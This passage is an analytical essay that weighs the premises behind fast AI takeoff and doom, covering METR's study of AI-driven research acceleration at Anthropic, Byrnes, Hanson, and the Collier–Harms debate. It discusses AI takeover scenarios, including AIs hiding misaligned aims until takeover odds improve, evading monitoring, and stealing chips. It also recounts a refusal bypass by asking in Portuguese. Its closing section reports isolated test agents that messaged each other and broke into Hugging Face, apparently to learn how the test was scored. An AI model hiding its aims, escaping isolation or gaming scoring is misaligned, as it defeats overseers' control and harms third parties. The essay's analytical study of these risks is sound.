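Suppose that coding used to take up a third of researchers' time. If extra code can easily stand in for other kinds of research work (an elasticity of substitution of 2), coding only has to be 4 times as fast as before to explain the eightfold increase. If it is a poor substitute (an elasticity of 0.5), coding has to be about 34 times as fast. In both cases, the researchers' overall productivity rises to between 1.9 and 2 times its earlier level. If coding used to take up only a fifth of their time, the figure is about 1.5 times. METR concluded that a gain of more than twofold was plausible. The true gain is smaller if much of the extra code has little value.

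Progress in AI then rises by less than researchers' productivity does. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, points out that AI assistance speeds up the research but does not give the company more chips or data. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Assume that half of all progress comes from better algorithms and half from growth in compute, which continues as before. Assume also that research labour and experiments matter equally to finding better algorithms, with an elasticity of 1, and that the number of experiments does not change:

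| Gain in research labour | Speed of algorithmic progress | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

On these assumptions, AI would have to multiply research labour ninefold to double overall progress. Linch accepts that progress has doubled, so he infers that AI must already be making research work much more than twice as fast. Someone who finds a ninefold gain implausible could use the same arithmetic to doubt that progress has doubled.

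Researchers' own estimates of their productivity have risen quickly. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic took seriously a claim that Mythos made its staff four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called this very unlikely, if it meant that AI helped as much as if every employee did four hours of work in each hour. By October, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express. This was double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

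Such answers are weak evidence. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR criticised the staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse response options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. People can easily remember an afternoon when Claude saved them a week of work, but it is much harder to estimate how long the whole project would have taken without it.

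### METR's investigation of Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out whether the company's progress had accelerated and how much of any acceleration came from AI. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on training, compute and test scores. METR reported its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

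Most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. Taken literally, this means that Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its earlier rate without AI's help. AI was mainly assisting human researchers and could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers reported early signs that it soon might.

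The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. By this measure, Anthropic's models have improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data include three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. They make a real difference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

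Readers cannot check the rest of the case because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended this by arguing that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. That is a good reason for secrecy if the finding is true, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgment.

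In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026), a critic of the concept, says Anthropic commissioned the report and notes that it came out shortly before the company sold shares to the public. Anthropic did invite METR and provide free use of its models, but METR took no payment. One member of the team turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. The timing still calls for caution, because investors may pay more for a company whose product improves itself.

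### Disputes about the doubling

The estimate of 1.9 depends on choices in the analysis, and METR got results from 1.1 to 2.9 when it varied them. When it included models from every developer, it got 1.4. METR suggests two explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, in which case part of the apparent acceleration comes from a starting point that was too low. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, in which case the scores understate how good Anthropic's models are relative to theirs.

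The philosopher Toby Ord also arrived at about 1.4, by a different method. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Ord pointed out that Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier Claude models. Larger runs tend to produce one-off jumps, and allowing for this one makes the remaining trend less steep. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Both could be right, since a company can stay on its long-run compute trend and still increase compute by an unusually large amount from one model to the next.

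Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the test scores were only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic left unredacted, and that METR had relied mainly on the redacted part. Rodriguez also cites the economist Karthik Tadepalli, who used public data to check the comparison between companies. Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced by it. His check supports the claim that Anthropic sped up, but doesn't show why.

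The claim that AI caused the acceleration is the weakest part of the argument. Anthropic's progress began to accelerate around October 2025, when Claude had become good enough to write code unaided for hours at a time, and Rodriguez treats this timing as evidence that AI was the cause. But METR itself thinks other factors probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. If so, the timing is weaker evidence, and the argument for AI as the cause depends on what has kept the pace up since. The public evidence on that consists of interviews, polls and METR's assurance that the redacted evidence pointed the same way.

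Test scores are also an imperfect measure of useful ability, and could overstate or understate progress. Anthropic's models now get near the top marks on many of its tests, which makes differences between them harder to measure, and nobody knows whether messy, real-world work has sped up as much. Rodriguez reports that METR found mathematics scores have not accelerated much, even while AI has been contributing to problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

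Anthropic's progress has probably accelerated, partly because of AI. A factor of 1.4 fits the public evidence about as well as a factor of 2. The higher figure deserves some extra weight because the people who favour it have seen more of the data and did not initially expect it.

Anthropic's position has shifted in the same direction. The company had planned to strengthen security and monitoring once AI crossed a threshold, speeding up its research enough to achieve two years of progress in one. In a public report in August, it said that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of that report was less certain and called a speedup of more than 2 "plausible". One of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, by METR's calculation. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section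 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

In September, Anthropic said in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of the pace of AI development. In November, according to Rodriguez, the company said in a filing for its share sale that it had crossed that threshold. It based this partly on what it expected from its next models. Investors may like the news, but Anthropic also has a reason not to exaggerate, since crossing the threshold commits it to expensive precautions.

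### Is the acceleration feeding itself?

Even if AI did double the pace of its own development, that could be a one-time increase. Premise 1 requires the pace to keep rising as better models take over more of the research. In September 2026, Tom Cunningham, who works on the economics of AI at METR, and his colleagues concluded that AI was helping to make better AI, but not yet by enough for that help alone to keep progress accelerating.

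Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who doubts that self-improvement will lead to a fast takeoff, went further in the same month. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam 2026), he argued that the laboratories' own data do not show an explosion. On his reading, the performance of OpenAI's models on the company's real research tasks had been flat. This is useful evidence because those tasks are closer to the work of developing AI than public tests are. But Naam wrote before METR published the best evidence against him, its figures for Anthropic's unreleased models.

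Mowshowitz lists three estimates of Anthropic's speed-up, all from within about six weeks: at least 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 system card, about 1.7 in a later system card, and 1.9 in METR's report. Each is an estimate of the average rate since October 2025, made with more models than the one before, so together they do not show that Anthropic sped up from 1.5 to 1.9 during those weeks. The estimates could have risen because the pace was increasing or because the first ones were too low.

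METR's investigation adds most to the theory through its findings on bottlenecks. One of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates implied that a shortage of compute for experiments would stop runaway self-improvement, and the other implied that it would not. METR looked for limits on algorithmic ideas, training compute, experiments and data at Anthropic and found nothing likely to prevent further progress over the next twelve months. However, its researchers changed their minds about the bottlenecks several times as they learned more, and Anthropic redacted the details. The finding makes a hard stop in 2027 less likely, but it doesn't show whether the same limits would hold back research going ten times as fast.

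Rodriguez describes what would follow if the speed-up kept growing. Two years of progress would take one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. These four steps would produce eight years of progress in less than two years. Davidson and Houlden's estimates lend the sequence some support. If software efficiency doubles eight times in two years of ordinary progress, as they assume, the sequence corresponds to returns to research (r) of about 1.14, close to their central estimate. But their model assumes that AI does all the research, and so far there is evidence for only the first step.

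### Forecasts and the *AI 2027* scenario

More than 20 researchers published a joint paper on the pace of AI in September 2026. They included the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They reported that, by some tentative extrapolations, AI will be automating months-long research projects by mid-2028. Their involvement shows that concern about rapid self-improvement extends well beyond Yudkowsky's circle, but the progress they describe is far slower than reaching superintelligence in a few weeks.

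Others expect automation sooner. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's index, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of the year. The extrapolation relies on a few months of data from one company, rated by its own models. Claude's share of the research has grown from almost nothing to a quarter mostly by taking on the tasks that suit AI best, and the rest may take longer.

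METR's report changed some experts' minds. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies these risks professionally, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. According to Rodriguez, Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong and that the report greatly raised his estimate of the chance of superintelligence within one to two years. Shlegeris puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three.

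Several of these commentators compare events with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research speeds up until, in its darker ending, a superintelligence escapes human control by the end of 2027. The acceleration that METR reported does not occur in the scenario until early 2027, so both Rodriguez and Mowshowitz consider the world to be a few months ahead of it. That is a creditable forecast for spring 2025, when AI wrote only a small part of the code even at leading companies. The comparison depends on METR's central estimate, however. If AI research is moving at 1.3 or 1.4 times its old pace, the world is not ahead of the scenario. The match also covers only the early part of the scenario. To get from a doubled pace to superintelligence, the scenario needs AI to take over the whole research process within months, and nothing that has happened so far tests that part.

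### What the evidence implies for premises 1 and 2

The evidence for Premise 1 is stronger than it was a year earlier. AI probably speeds up AI research at Anthropic enough to show in the company's overall rate of progress, and METR found no obvious obstacle to further speedup. The feedback loop remains unproven. To establish it, researchers would need to see the pace rise again as stronger models arrive, after accounting for larger training runs and better human ideas. A few more rounds of measurement at Anthropic and a comparable investigation at OpenAI or Google could settle much of this within about a year.

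Premise 2 has much less support. At twice the old pace, which is METR's estimate of the current pace, the six years of progress that Davidson and Houlden associate with a jump to superintelligence would take three years. Fitting them into six months would require 12 times the old pace, and fitting them into a week would require more than 300 times. No company has reported an AI that can do all AI research by itself. The evidence from 2026 makes a takeoff lasting a year or two more plausible, and gives some reason to worry about a shorter one if research becomes fully automatic. The case for a takeoff of days or weeks still rests on Yudkowsky's arguments from evolution and Byrnes's expectation of a different kind of AI.

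## Could one project leap ahead of everyone else?

Premise 3 is that one project has a very fast takeoff and pulls so far ahead that its AI could overpower all rivals combined. A small group might discover a much better kind of AI that the big companies have missed, which is what Byrnes expects. Or a leading company might improve its AI faster than its rivals until they can no longer catch up. The acceleration at Anthropic is relevant to the company scenario but provides little evidence about Byrnes's, which depends on a method that nobody has found yet.

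### Byrnes's case for a small project

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues in five steps, and he admits that he does not defend all of them there:

1. Large language models will never become superintelligent. Byrnes says this is his belief and that he won't argue for it.
2. A simpler and far more efficient way of learning exists. He argues for this from the human brain.
3. Training an AI in this way needs only about one gaming graphics card. He does not defend this in the essay, though he links to an earlier post about it.
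4. Once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, 0 to 30 person-years of research will make it superintelligent. He gives reasons for expecting a small number, but the number itself is a guess.
5. One small group can therefore go from an obscure system to superintelligence within two years, and perhaps within a week. He infers this from how little compute and research he expects it to need.

The argument from the brain is about its outer layer, the cortex, which has about 100 million similar units. Byrnes thinks the cortex runs a single general learning algorithm that starts out knowing almost nothing. The instructions for building it have to fit in the genome. Like Yudkowsky, he stresses how little evolution had to change an ape's brain to produce one that could do science. A person can also learn to operate an unfamiliar robot in a few hours, without a research project to make that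 possible. Byrnes expects one AI design to pick up new skills the same way.

This is good evidence that an AI could learn from far less data than language models use, but weaker evidence that the method is simple enough for a few people to develop quickly. One commenter on the essay pointed out that the genome has room for 20 separate innovations, each possibly hard to discover.

Byrnes's figures for compute are at least consistent with one another. He guesses that training would take less than a thousandth of the compute that companies were using for language models in 2022, and he expects a researcher with about ten of Nvidia's H100 chips to train the new AI in a couple of weeks. OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4. Ten H100s running at their full rated speed could do a thousandth of that in just over three weeks.

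Byrnes expects so little further research because a brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, whereas language models get most of their ability from imitating human text. Imitation makes language models useful early, but it helps less near the limits of what humans know. Without it, a brain-like AI would be useless for a long time. By the time it could do valuable work that language models can't, its developers would have solved nearly all the hard problems. Byrnes compares this to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. He says that reaching the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but going far beyond it took very little more. Once the hard problems were solved, developers could enlarge the brain-like AI, speed it up and run many copies.

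### Would anyone get a warning?

One objection is that if such a powerful method existed, someone would already have found it. Byrnes concedes that profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that could have happened many years earlier. His exceptions include wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He adds that the Riemann hypothesis remains unproven despite a million-dollar prize, though its proof may turn out to be elegant. These examples make a late discovery believable, but wheeled suitcases did not give anyone power over their rivals. Nuclear chain reactions are much closer to what he has in mind, but physicists around the world knew about fission years before one government turned it into a weapon at enormous expense.

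Other critics think that language models will reach superintelligence before any new method is ready. In the essay, Byrnes replies only that he doesn't believe this and that people should find out fairly soon. Or language models might discover the new method themselves, as AI gradually takes over AI research. Byrnes expected them to remain research aids comparable to a search engine. That looks less likely now that, by Anthropic's own estimate, Claude leads a quarter of the company's research. He also argues that it doesn't matter who finds the method, because the most dangerous period comes afterwards. However, if a large company's AI agents find it, others will already be watching that company, and most of its competitors will have capable AI agents too.

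Ryan Greenblatt raised a more detailed objection in the comments. He expects the new method to work badly at first, when researchers have found only some of its parts. They could compensate by using far more compute or by combining it with language models. So more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone with a large cluster should be able to train a system that automates big parts of AI research. Greenblatt also disputes the comparison with AlphaZero. He estimates that going from skilled human play at Go to strongly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times as much compute, which a small group might not be able to afford.

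Byrnes accepts that early versions would be weak, but he argues that nobody would notice them because people already have better language models. He also thinks that adding imitation would hold the new method back. Another commenter supported him by comparing the brain to a steam engine. Engineers developed the steam engine gradually, through cruder engines that worked, but someone who copies a finished engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. Researchers who copy the brain could be in the same position, even though evolution built it from parts that were each useful.

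Greenblatt's argument about compute is stronger than Byrnes's. Companies have large clusters and strong reasons to try anything promising on them, so it would be surprising if nobody used the method at large scale before it became efficient enough to run on a gaming card. But Byrnes's reply shows that the warning might be hard to recognise.

Research on existing AI also suggests that better methods usually favour projects with a lot of compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that AI training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tested the main innovations on small models and could explain less than a tenfold gain. In a summary for MIT FutureTech, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the researchers attribute most of the past decade's gains to innovations that help more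 as compute increases. A small group with little compute could therefore have known the same methods and benefited much less from them.

Byrnes responded to this kind of evidence in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He thinks language models improve gradually over a long time because they rely on huge amounts of data and compute, which a brain-like AI would not. He may be right, but this explanation makes his case very hard to test, because almost no evidence from existing AI can count against it.

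### What recent models changed

Byrnes revisited his views in March 2026 on the Doom Debates podcast episode *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*. The host, Liron, a software engineer, said that he hardly looked at his own code any more because AI agents wrote it. Byrnes said he had never had a firm view of how far language models would go, but that he would probably have guessed too low. He also stopped saying that they would "plateau", pointing out that chess programs keep getting better at chess without becoming able to do everything else.

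Byrnes still thinks that language models lack an essential human ability. Humans invent concepts, absorb them and use them to invent more, and they have done this for thousands of years without outside help. A language model can take notes on a new idea, but it does not keep rebuilding its knowledge around it. Byrnes doubts that millions of language models, sealed off for thousands of years with a virtual world to explore, could invent science from nothing. Nobody can run that test, but he also suggested an easier one, in which a person spends a year inventing a strange programming language and never puts it online. He guessed that Claude Code would be worse at using the language than its inventor, but said he wasn't certain.

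On the podcast, Byrnes accepted a comparison of language models to aeroplanes and of the next kind of AI to rockets. Someone who cared only about aeroplanes would see no value in a better heat shield, even though it is essential for a rocket. In the same way, he argues, people may not notice progress towards the next kind of AI because it doesn't improve language models. He still expects that kind of AI to go from obscurity to superintelligence in a year or two, or less.

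By the summer of 2026, Byrnes was arguing in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* that the newest models still rely mainly on imitation rather than reinforcement learning (RL), in which developers reward an AI for successful results. One reader found it persuasive that an AI learns something from every word it imitates, whereas RL needs vastly more text to teach it anything new. Even if Byrnes is right about where the models' ability comes from, that ability has kept growing, which gives language models a better chance of reaching superintelligence first than they seemed to have when he wrote the original essay.

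### Hanson's conditions

Hanson doubts that any project, large or small, could leave the rest of the world behind. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he sets out what a local takeoff would require. An AI would have to find a way of improving itself that was:

- far faster than any earlier method;
- useful across a very wide range of tasks;
- able to keep producing gains over many orders of magnitude;
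- secret for long enough that only one project benefited.

Hanson thinks that very large jumps, broadly useful technologies and long-kept secrets are each quite rare, and that a technology with all three features is rarer still. *What are reasonable AI fears*, an online post that quotes the essay at length, gives his estimate for the whole scenario as "much less than one percent". But that scenario also requires the AI to become an agent with its own goals, those goals to change radically and its owners not to notice. His probability for premise 3 alone should therefore be higher.

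A reader of the post objected that these conditions are not independent, since an AI that could improve itself would probably also make large jumps. If a large jump, broad usefulness and lasting secrecy each had a one in ten chance and were unrelated, all three would occur together one time in a thousand. But if a large jump, once it happened, had an even chance of being broadly useful and an even chance of staying secret, the combined chance would be one in 40. These numbers are only illustrations, but when events are linked, a record of each being rare can make the combination look less likely than it is.

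Secrecy may also be easier than Hanson assumes. Anthropic has kept most details of its speed-up from competitors. But employees change jobs, and rivals can learn a lot from a product once it is on sale. Byrnes's small group would have less trouble keeping secrets, because hardly anyone would be trying to find out what it was doing.

Hanson argues more generally that if better software helps people write better software, and everyone can buy it, the whole industry speeds up and nobody gets ahead. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his observation that innovations are usually tiny compared with the world economy. Hanson does expect the whole economy to grow very fast eventually, so he and Yudkowsky disagree mostly about whether that growth will be concentrated in one project.

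Hanson has also argued that intelligence consists of thousands of specialised skills, which one project could not improve all at once. Language models have weakened this argument, because developers have improved a wide range of skills by training one general system. But those developers needed whole industries to supply the chips and data, as Hanson would have predicted.

### How long do leads last?

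So far, rivals have caught up quickly. OpenAI made the first three models in the earlier table of time horizons, and Anthropic made the fourth. OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which got similar scores on many mathematics and programming tests. R1 was also an open model, which anyone could download and run.

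Followers can often catch up with less compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* compares two open models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3. Meta's final training run took about 30.8 million chip-hours, or about four months on 10,000 chips. DeepSeek used 2.8 million chip-hours on weaker chips and still produced a frontier model. But even DeepSeek's run would have taken a single chip more than 300 years, and its most important innovations work best at large scale. The comparison shows that a well-equipped company can catch up, but not that a few people in a basement could.

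The compute needed to match an existing model falls each year, but estimates of how fast vary widely. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes quotes three estimates that imply it falls by a factor of roughly three to four a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a factor of 16 or 60, depending on the calculation, and its final estimate for the next year is about 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. In an online discussion of the MIRI paper, a critic replied that the high figures depend on a few models. Developers are thought to have used unusually large amounts of compute on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with much less.

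These rates imply very different delays for a follower whose supply of chips does not grow:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Delay with a tenth of the leader's compute | Delay with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 50 months |
| 20 times | 9 months | 18 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 13 months |

In practice, followers also buy more chips, which shortens the delay. The calculation assumes that they can find or copy the necessary methods, which may get harder as companies publish less.

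Public rankings can also understate a lead, because companies use their best models internally before releasing them, as with the three unreleased models in METR's investigation of Anthropic. If a company keeps a model to itself for six months, a rival that matches its latest public model is still six months behind. But the rival may have unreleased models too, so outsiders can't be sure who is ahead or by how much.

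A lead of a few months would matter much more if AI research kept accelerating. In Rodriguez's four-step sequence, each step produces two years' worth of progress. The first step takes one year, and each later step takes half as long as the one before. A rival that starts the same sequence six months later begins half a year of ordinary progress behind. By the time the leader has finished all four steps, it has made eight years of progress and the rival only three and a half, so the gap has grown ninefold, to four and a half years. This is a more plausible route to premise 3 than a basement project, because it can begin with the kind of small lead that companies already have. But it requires the acceleration to continue and the rival to be unable to copy the leader's methods in the meantime.

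### From a lead to a decisive strategic advantage

A project could have the best AI and still lack the decisive strategic advantage that premise 3 requires. Suppose one company owns 5% of the world's AI chips, and the owners of the other 95% all have equally efficient software. To do as much AI work as all of them combined, the company would need software 19 times as efficient as theirs. A project with a millionth of the chips would need software about a million times as efficient.

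That comparison only works if intelligence can be added up, and sometimes it can't. A thousand beginners voting on each move would not beat a chess grandmaster. Similarly, a sufficiently superior AI might find strategies that any number of weaker ones would miss. But much of what matters in a conflict depends on physical resources, such as factories, power stations and armies, and an AI that is far better at planning still has to get control of them.

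Byrnes thinks one project could leap ahead of everyone else. He borrows the term "free energy" for opportunities to gain power that nobody has yet taken, such as poorly secured chips, profitable investments and people who are easy to manipulate. Christiano hopes trustworthy AIs will use up these opportunities before a dangerous AI arrives. Byrnes replies that a much more intelligent AI would find new ones that weaker AIs had overlooked. It could steal chips, use them to become more capable and then steal more. He doesn't think a few intermediate generations of AI would prevent this, because at least one generation would still be far enough ahead of the last to have an overwhelming advantage.

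This is a serious argument if the new AI is as far ahead as Byrnes expects and arrives within months. It is much weaker if AI improves in small steps. Rivals would then have time to secure their chips with AI nearly as good as the attacker's, and some defences, such as disconnecting a system from the internet, work even against a cleverer opponent. Byrnes also expects that an AI could survive without humans soon after it appeared, but he defends that claim elsewhere. Until an AI could run power stations and chip factories itself, destroying humanity would also destroy its means of survival.

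The evidence for premise 3 is therefore weaker than the evidence for premise 1. One company might well gain a large lead in AI research over the next few years. But to turn that lead into a decisive advantage, the company or its AI would have to overcome rivals with far more resources before those rivals understood what was happening. Until it succeeded, a government could still end the project by cutting off electricity to its data centres.

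## Does the case for doom need a fast takeoff?

Yudkowsky and Soares say that doom requires neither a takeoff lasting only days or weeks nor one project able to overpower all the others. If it required both, the case for doom would be weak, because there is little evidence for either. The most detailed argument about this began when Collier reviewed their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (IABIED). Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, wrote a long reply, and Collier answered him.

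### Collier's exchange with Harms

The original version of Collier's review called the intelligence explosion "load-bearing for everything that follows" in the book. Harms (2025) replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the book's core argument does not depend on it. For example, the book's reasons for expecting a misaligned AI that seeks power would be the same however slowly AI improved.

The book also tells a story about an AI called Sable that takes over the world. According to Harms, Sable cannot improve itself much until it controls the planet, and Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the story that way to show that their argument doesn't need an intelligence explosion. It doesn't need a single dominant AI either, since the book allows for thousands of superhuman AIs that wait until an attack would succeed.

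Collier conceded part of this. In earlier drafts she had tried to distinguish foom, intelligence explosion, fast takeoff and discontinuity, but she then chose the most extreme wording, which she agreed was inaccurate. She still maintains that the book's argument requires a "pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and earlier systems, because without one people could learn from those systems. She mainly objects to the book's certainty. She would agree that there is an unacceptably high chance of everyone dying, but the book tries to show that everyone definitely will.

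They also disagreed about whether Sable's story is itself discontinuous. In the story, engineers leave Sable to think for 16 hours overnight, and it works out how to escape. Collier reads this as an AI waking up with new abilities and desires. Another commenter objected that Sable only does what existing models already do, but better, and that real models have improved by similar amounts in one generation. A third pointed out that the important change is that Sable starts to think in a way the company's monitoring tools can't follow, so safeguards that worked the day before stop working.

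Safeguards could fail unexpectedly without a big jump in AI ability. The book gives the example of chatbots that developers had trained, in English, to refuse dangerous requests. In 2024, users could still get round the training by asking in Portuguese. The example supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that safeguards fail in unexpected ways. It also supports Collier, because people found the flaw in a system too weak to do much harm.

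The story is less convincing about how people would behave. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, points out that Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, yet its makers do no real safety testing and the world has no meaningful AI regulation. When intelligence agencies detect Sable's cyberattacks, they blame human hackers. In a slow takeoff, people would have years of experience with capable AI before a system like Sable existed, and they would probably be more suspicious.

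### What "one shot" means

Harms compares superintelligence to an asteroid heading for Earth that people have discovered late. Engineers have learned a lot from earlier space missions that would help them deflect it, but they get only one attempt. He argues that people can likewise learn from weaker AIs, but won't get a second chance with the first AI that could take over the world.

The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that the attempt will fail. In 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid and changed its orbit. People would still have only one chance to deflect a dangerous asteroid, but that test makes them more likely to succeed. Christiano makes a similar point about AI in a passage that *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes. He accepts that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but he rejects the claim that people can't learn anything about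 alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. He thinks Yudkowsky often confuses the two claims.

A sufficiently critical try is the first AI so powerful that, if it were misaligned, nobody could stop or correct it. With this term, the argument has three steps:

1. Somebody will build such an AI.
2. If it is misaligned, the loss will be permanent.
3. What people learn from weaker AIs will not be enough to align it.

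Harms is right that the permanence of the loss follows from the definition, whether takeoff lasts a week or thirty years. But the definition doesn't show that anyone will build such an AI, or that its makers will fail to align it.

Collier questions whether every misaligned superintelligence would be powerful enough to take over the world. That depends on the world as well as the AI, so no fixed level of intelligence is enough. An AI might exceed human experts at everything and still be unable to defeat humanity on its own. For example, the biologists she consulted doubted that an AI could design the kind of biological weapons or tools described in takeover scenarios without many slow experiments. Better defences would also raise the ability an AI would need, but AI may improve faster than the defences do.

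She also doubts that existing methods are bound to fail. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* also quotes the philosopher Will MacAskill, who explains how people might succeed without having to align a superintelligence using only today's knowledge. Humans and AIs slightly below human level would align the first AGI, which would then help them align a slightly better one, and so on.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust, and that humans can't tell which proposed solutions are right. Kraus answers that an AI might give useful help long before it could do all the work alone. Anthropic's evidence partly supports him, since Claude already leads part of the company's research and has not tried to seize power. But someone still has to judge the results, and the AI agents Kirgis and colleagues tested were much worse at that than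 at engineering.

### The gradualist case

Gradualists doubt that there will ever be a sufficiently critical try. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) ask why anyone should expect a sharp line between AIs that are too weak to resist control and AIs that can destroy humanity. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and published the essay on its website, so they have a commercial interest in the answer.

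Barnett and colleagues compare developing AI with genetically engineering people to be more intelligent. After enough generations, the engineered people could easily defeat everyone else, but parents and governments could notice problems and change course during the many generations before that. They also give the example of Microsoft, which governments can't simply switch off but which can't take over the world. Barnett and colleagues expect AIs to spend a long time in that middle range, where people can still find and correct mistakes.

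On this view, AIs take over more jobs, manage more money and gain more influence with each release, and no one system is ever "the" superintelligence. People fix the faults they find in each release before the next one. A flawed release does limited damage because no single system controls very much. Barnett and colleagues note that cars and aeroplanes became safer this way. They say the same process has worked for language models, which became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

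The examples have weaknesses. A generation of humans takes decades to grow up, while new AI models arrive every few months. Microsoft consists of people who can refuse orders or go to the police. A good record with weaker systems helps only if the same kind of correction keeps working. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* argues that if people can keep seeing and fixing problems, humanity probably survives. The worrying cases are those where they can't, and a long list of successes may be weak evidence about those cases.

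The main positions can be set out as answers to two questions:

| | Will there be a sufficiently critical try? | Could lessons from weaker AIs be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | Yes | Probably not, though they help |
| Christiano | Yes | They can teach people something important |
| Collier | Not necessarily, since it depends on the world's defences | Possibly, if progress is gradual |
| Barnett and colleagues | Probably not | Yes, as with earlier technologies |

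### Could an AI hide its aims?

Even if ability grows smoothly, behaviour might change suddenly. Suppose four successive AIs would have a 1%, 10%, 50% and 95% chance of succeeding if they tried to take over. Misaligned AIs that planned ahead might behave well until their chances were good. Their developers would see several generations of apparently safe systems, and would not find out that their training had failed until it was too late to correct it. In that case, a slow takeoff could even mislead people, because each apparently safe release would make them more confident about the next.

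This is the best reason to think that doom could follow from gradual progress, but it requires the AI to have a lasting aim that conflicts with human aims, know to hide that aim, and hide it in every test. Harms himself says it is hard to know whether the first dangerous AI will behave much like current models. Sceptics add that such scheming is an assumption, and that a chain of assumptions like this can't support near-certainty.

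Some misaligned AIs might also act before they are likely to succeed. A commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* accepts that an AI with only a 10% chance of succeeding might try anyway if it expected a more capable AI to replace it. A failed attempt would be a very clear warning, but developers would still have to act on it, and it would not show them how to align an AI with a 95% chance of succeeding.

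People don't always act on warnings. One commenter on *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* uses the space shuttle Challenger to show that engineering can fail all at once. In 1986, cold weather stopped a seal in one of its boosters from working, and the shuttle broke apart. But engineers had been finding damage to these seals after flights for years, and some of them argued against the launch.

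### A partial test in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) gives OpenAI's account.

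METR also investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the main purpose seemed to be to learn how the test's scoring worked.

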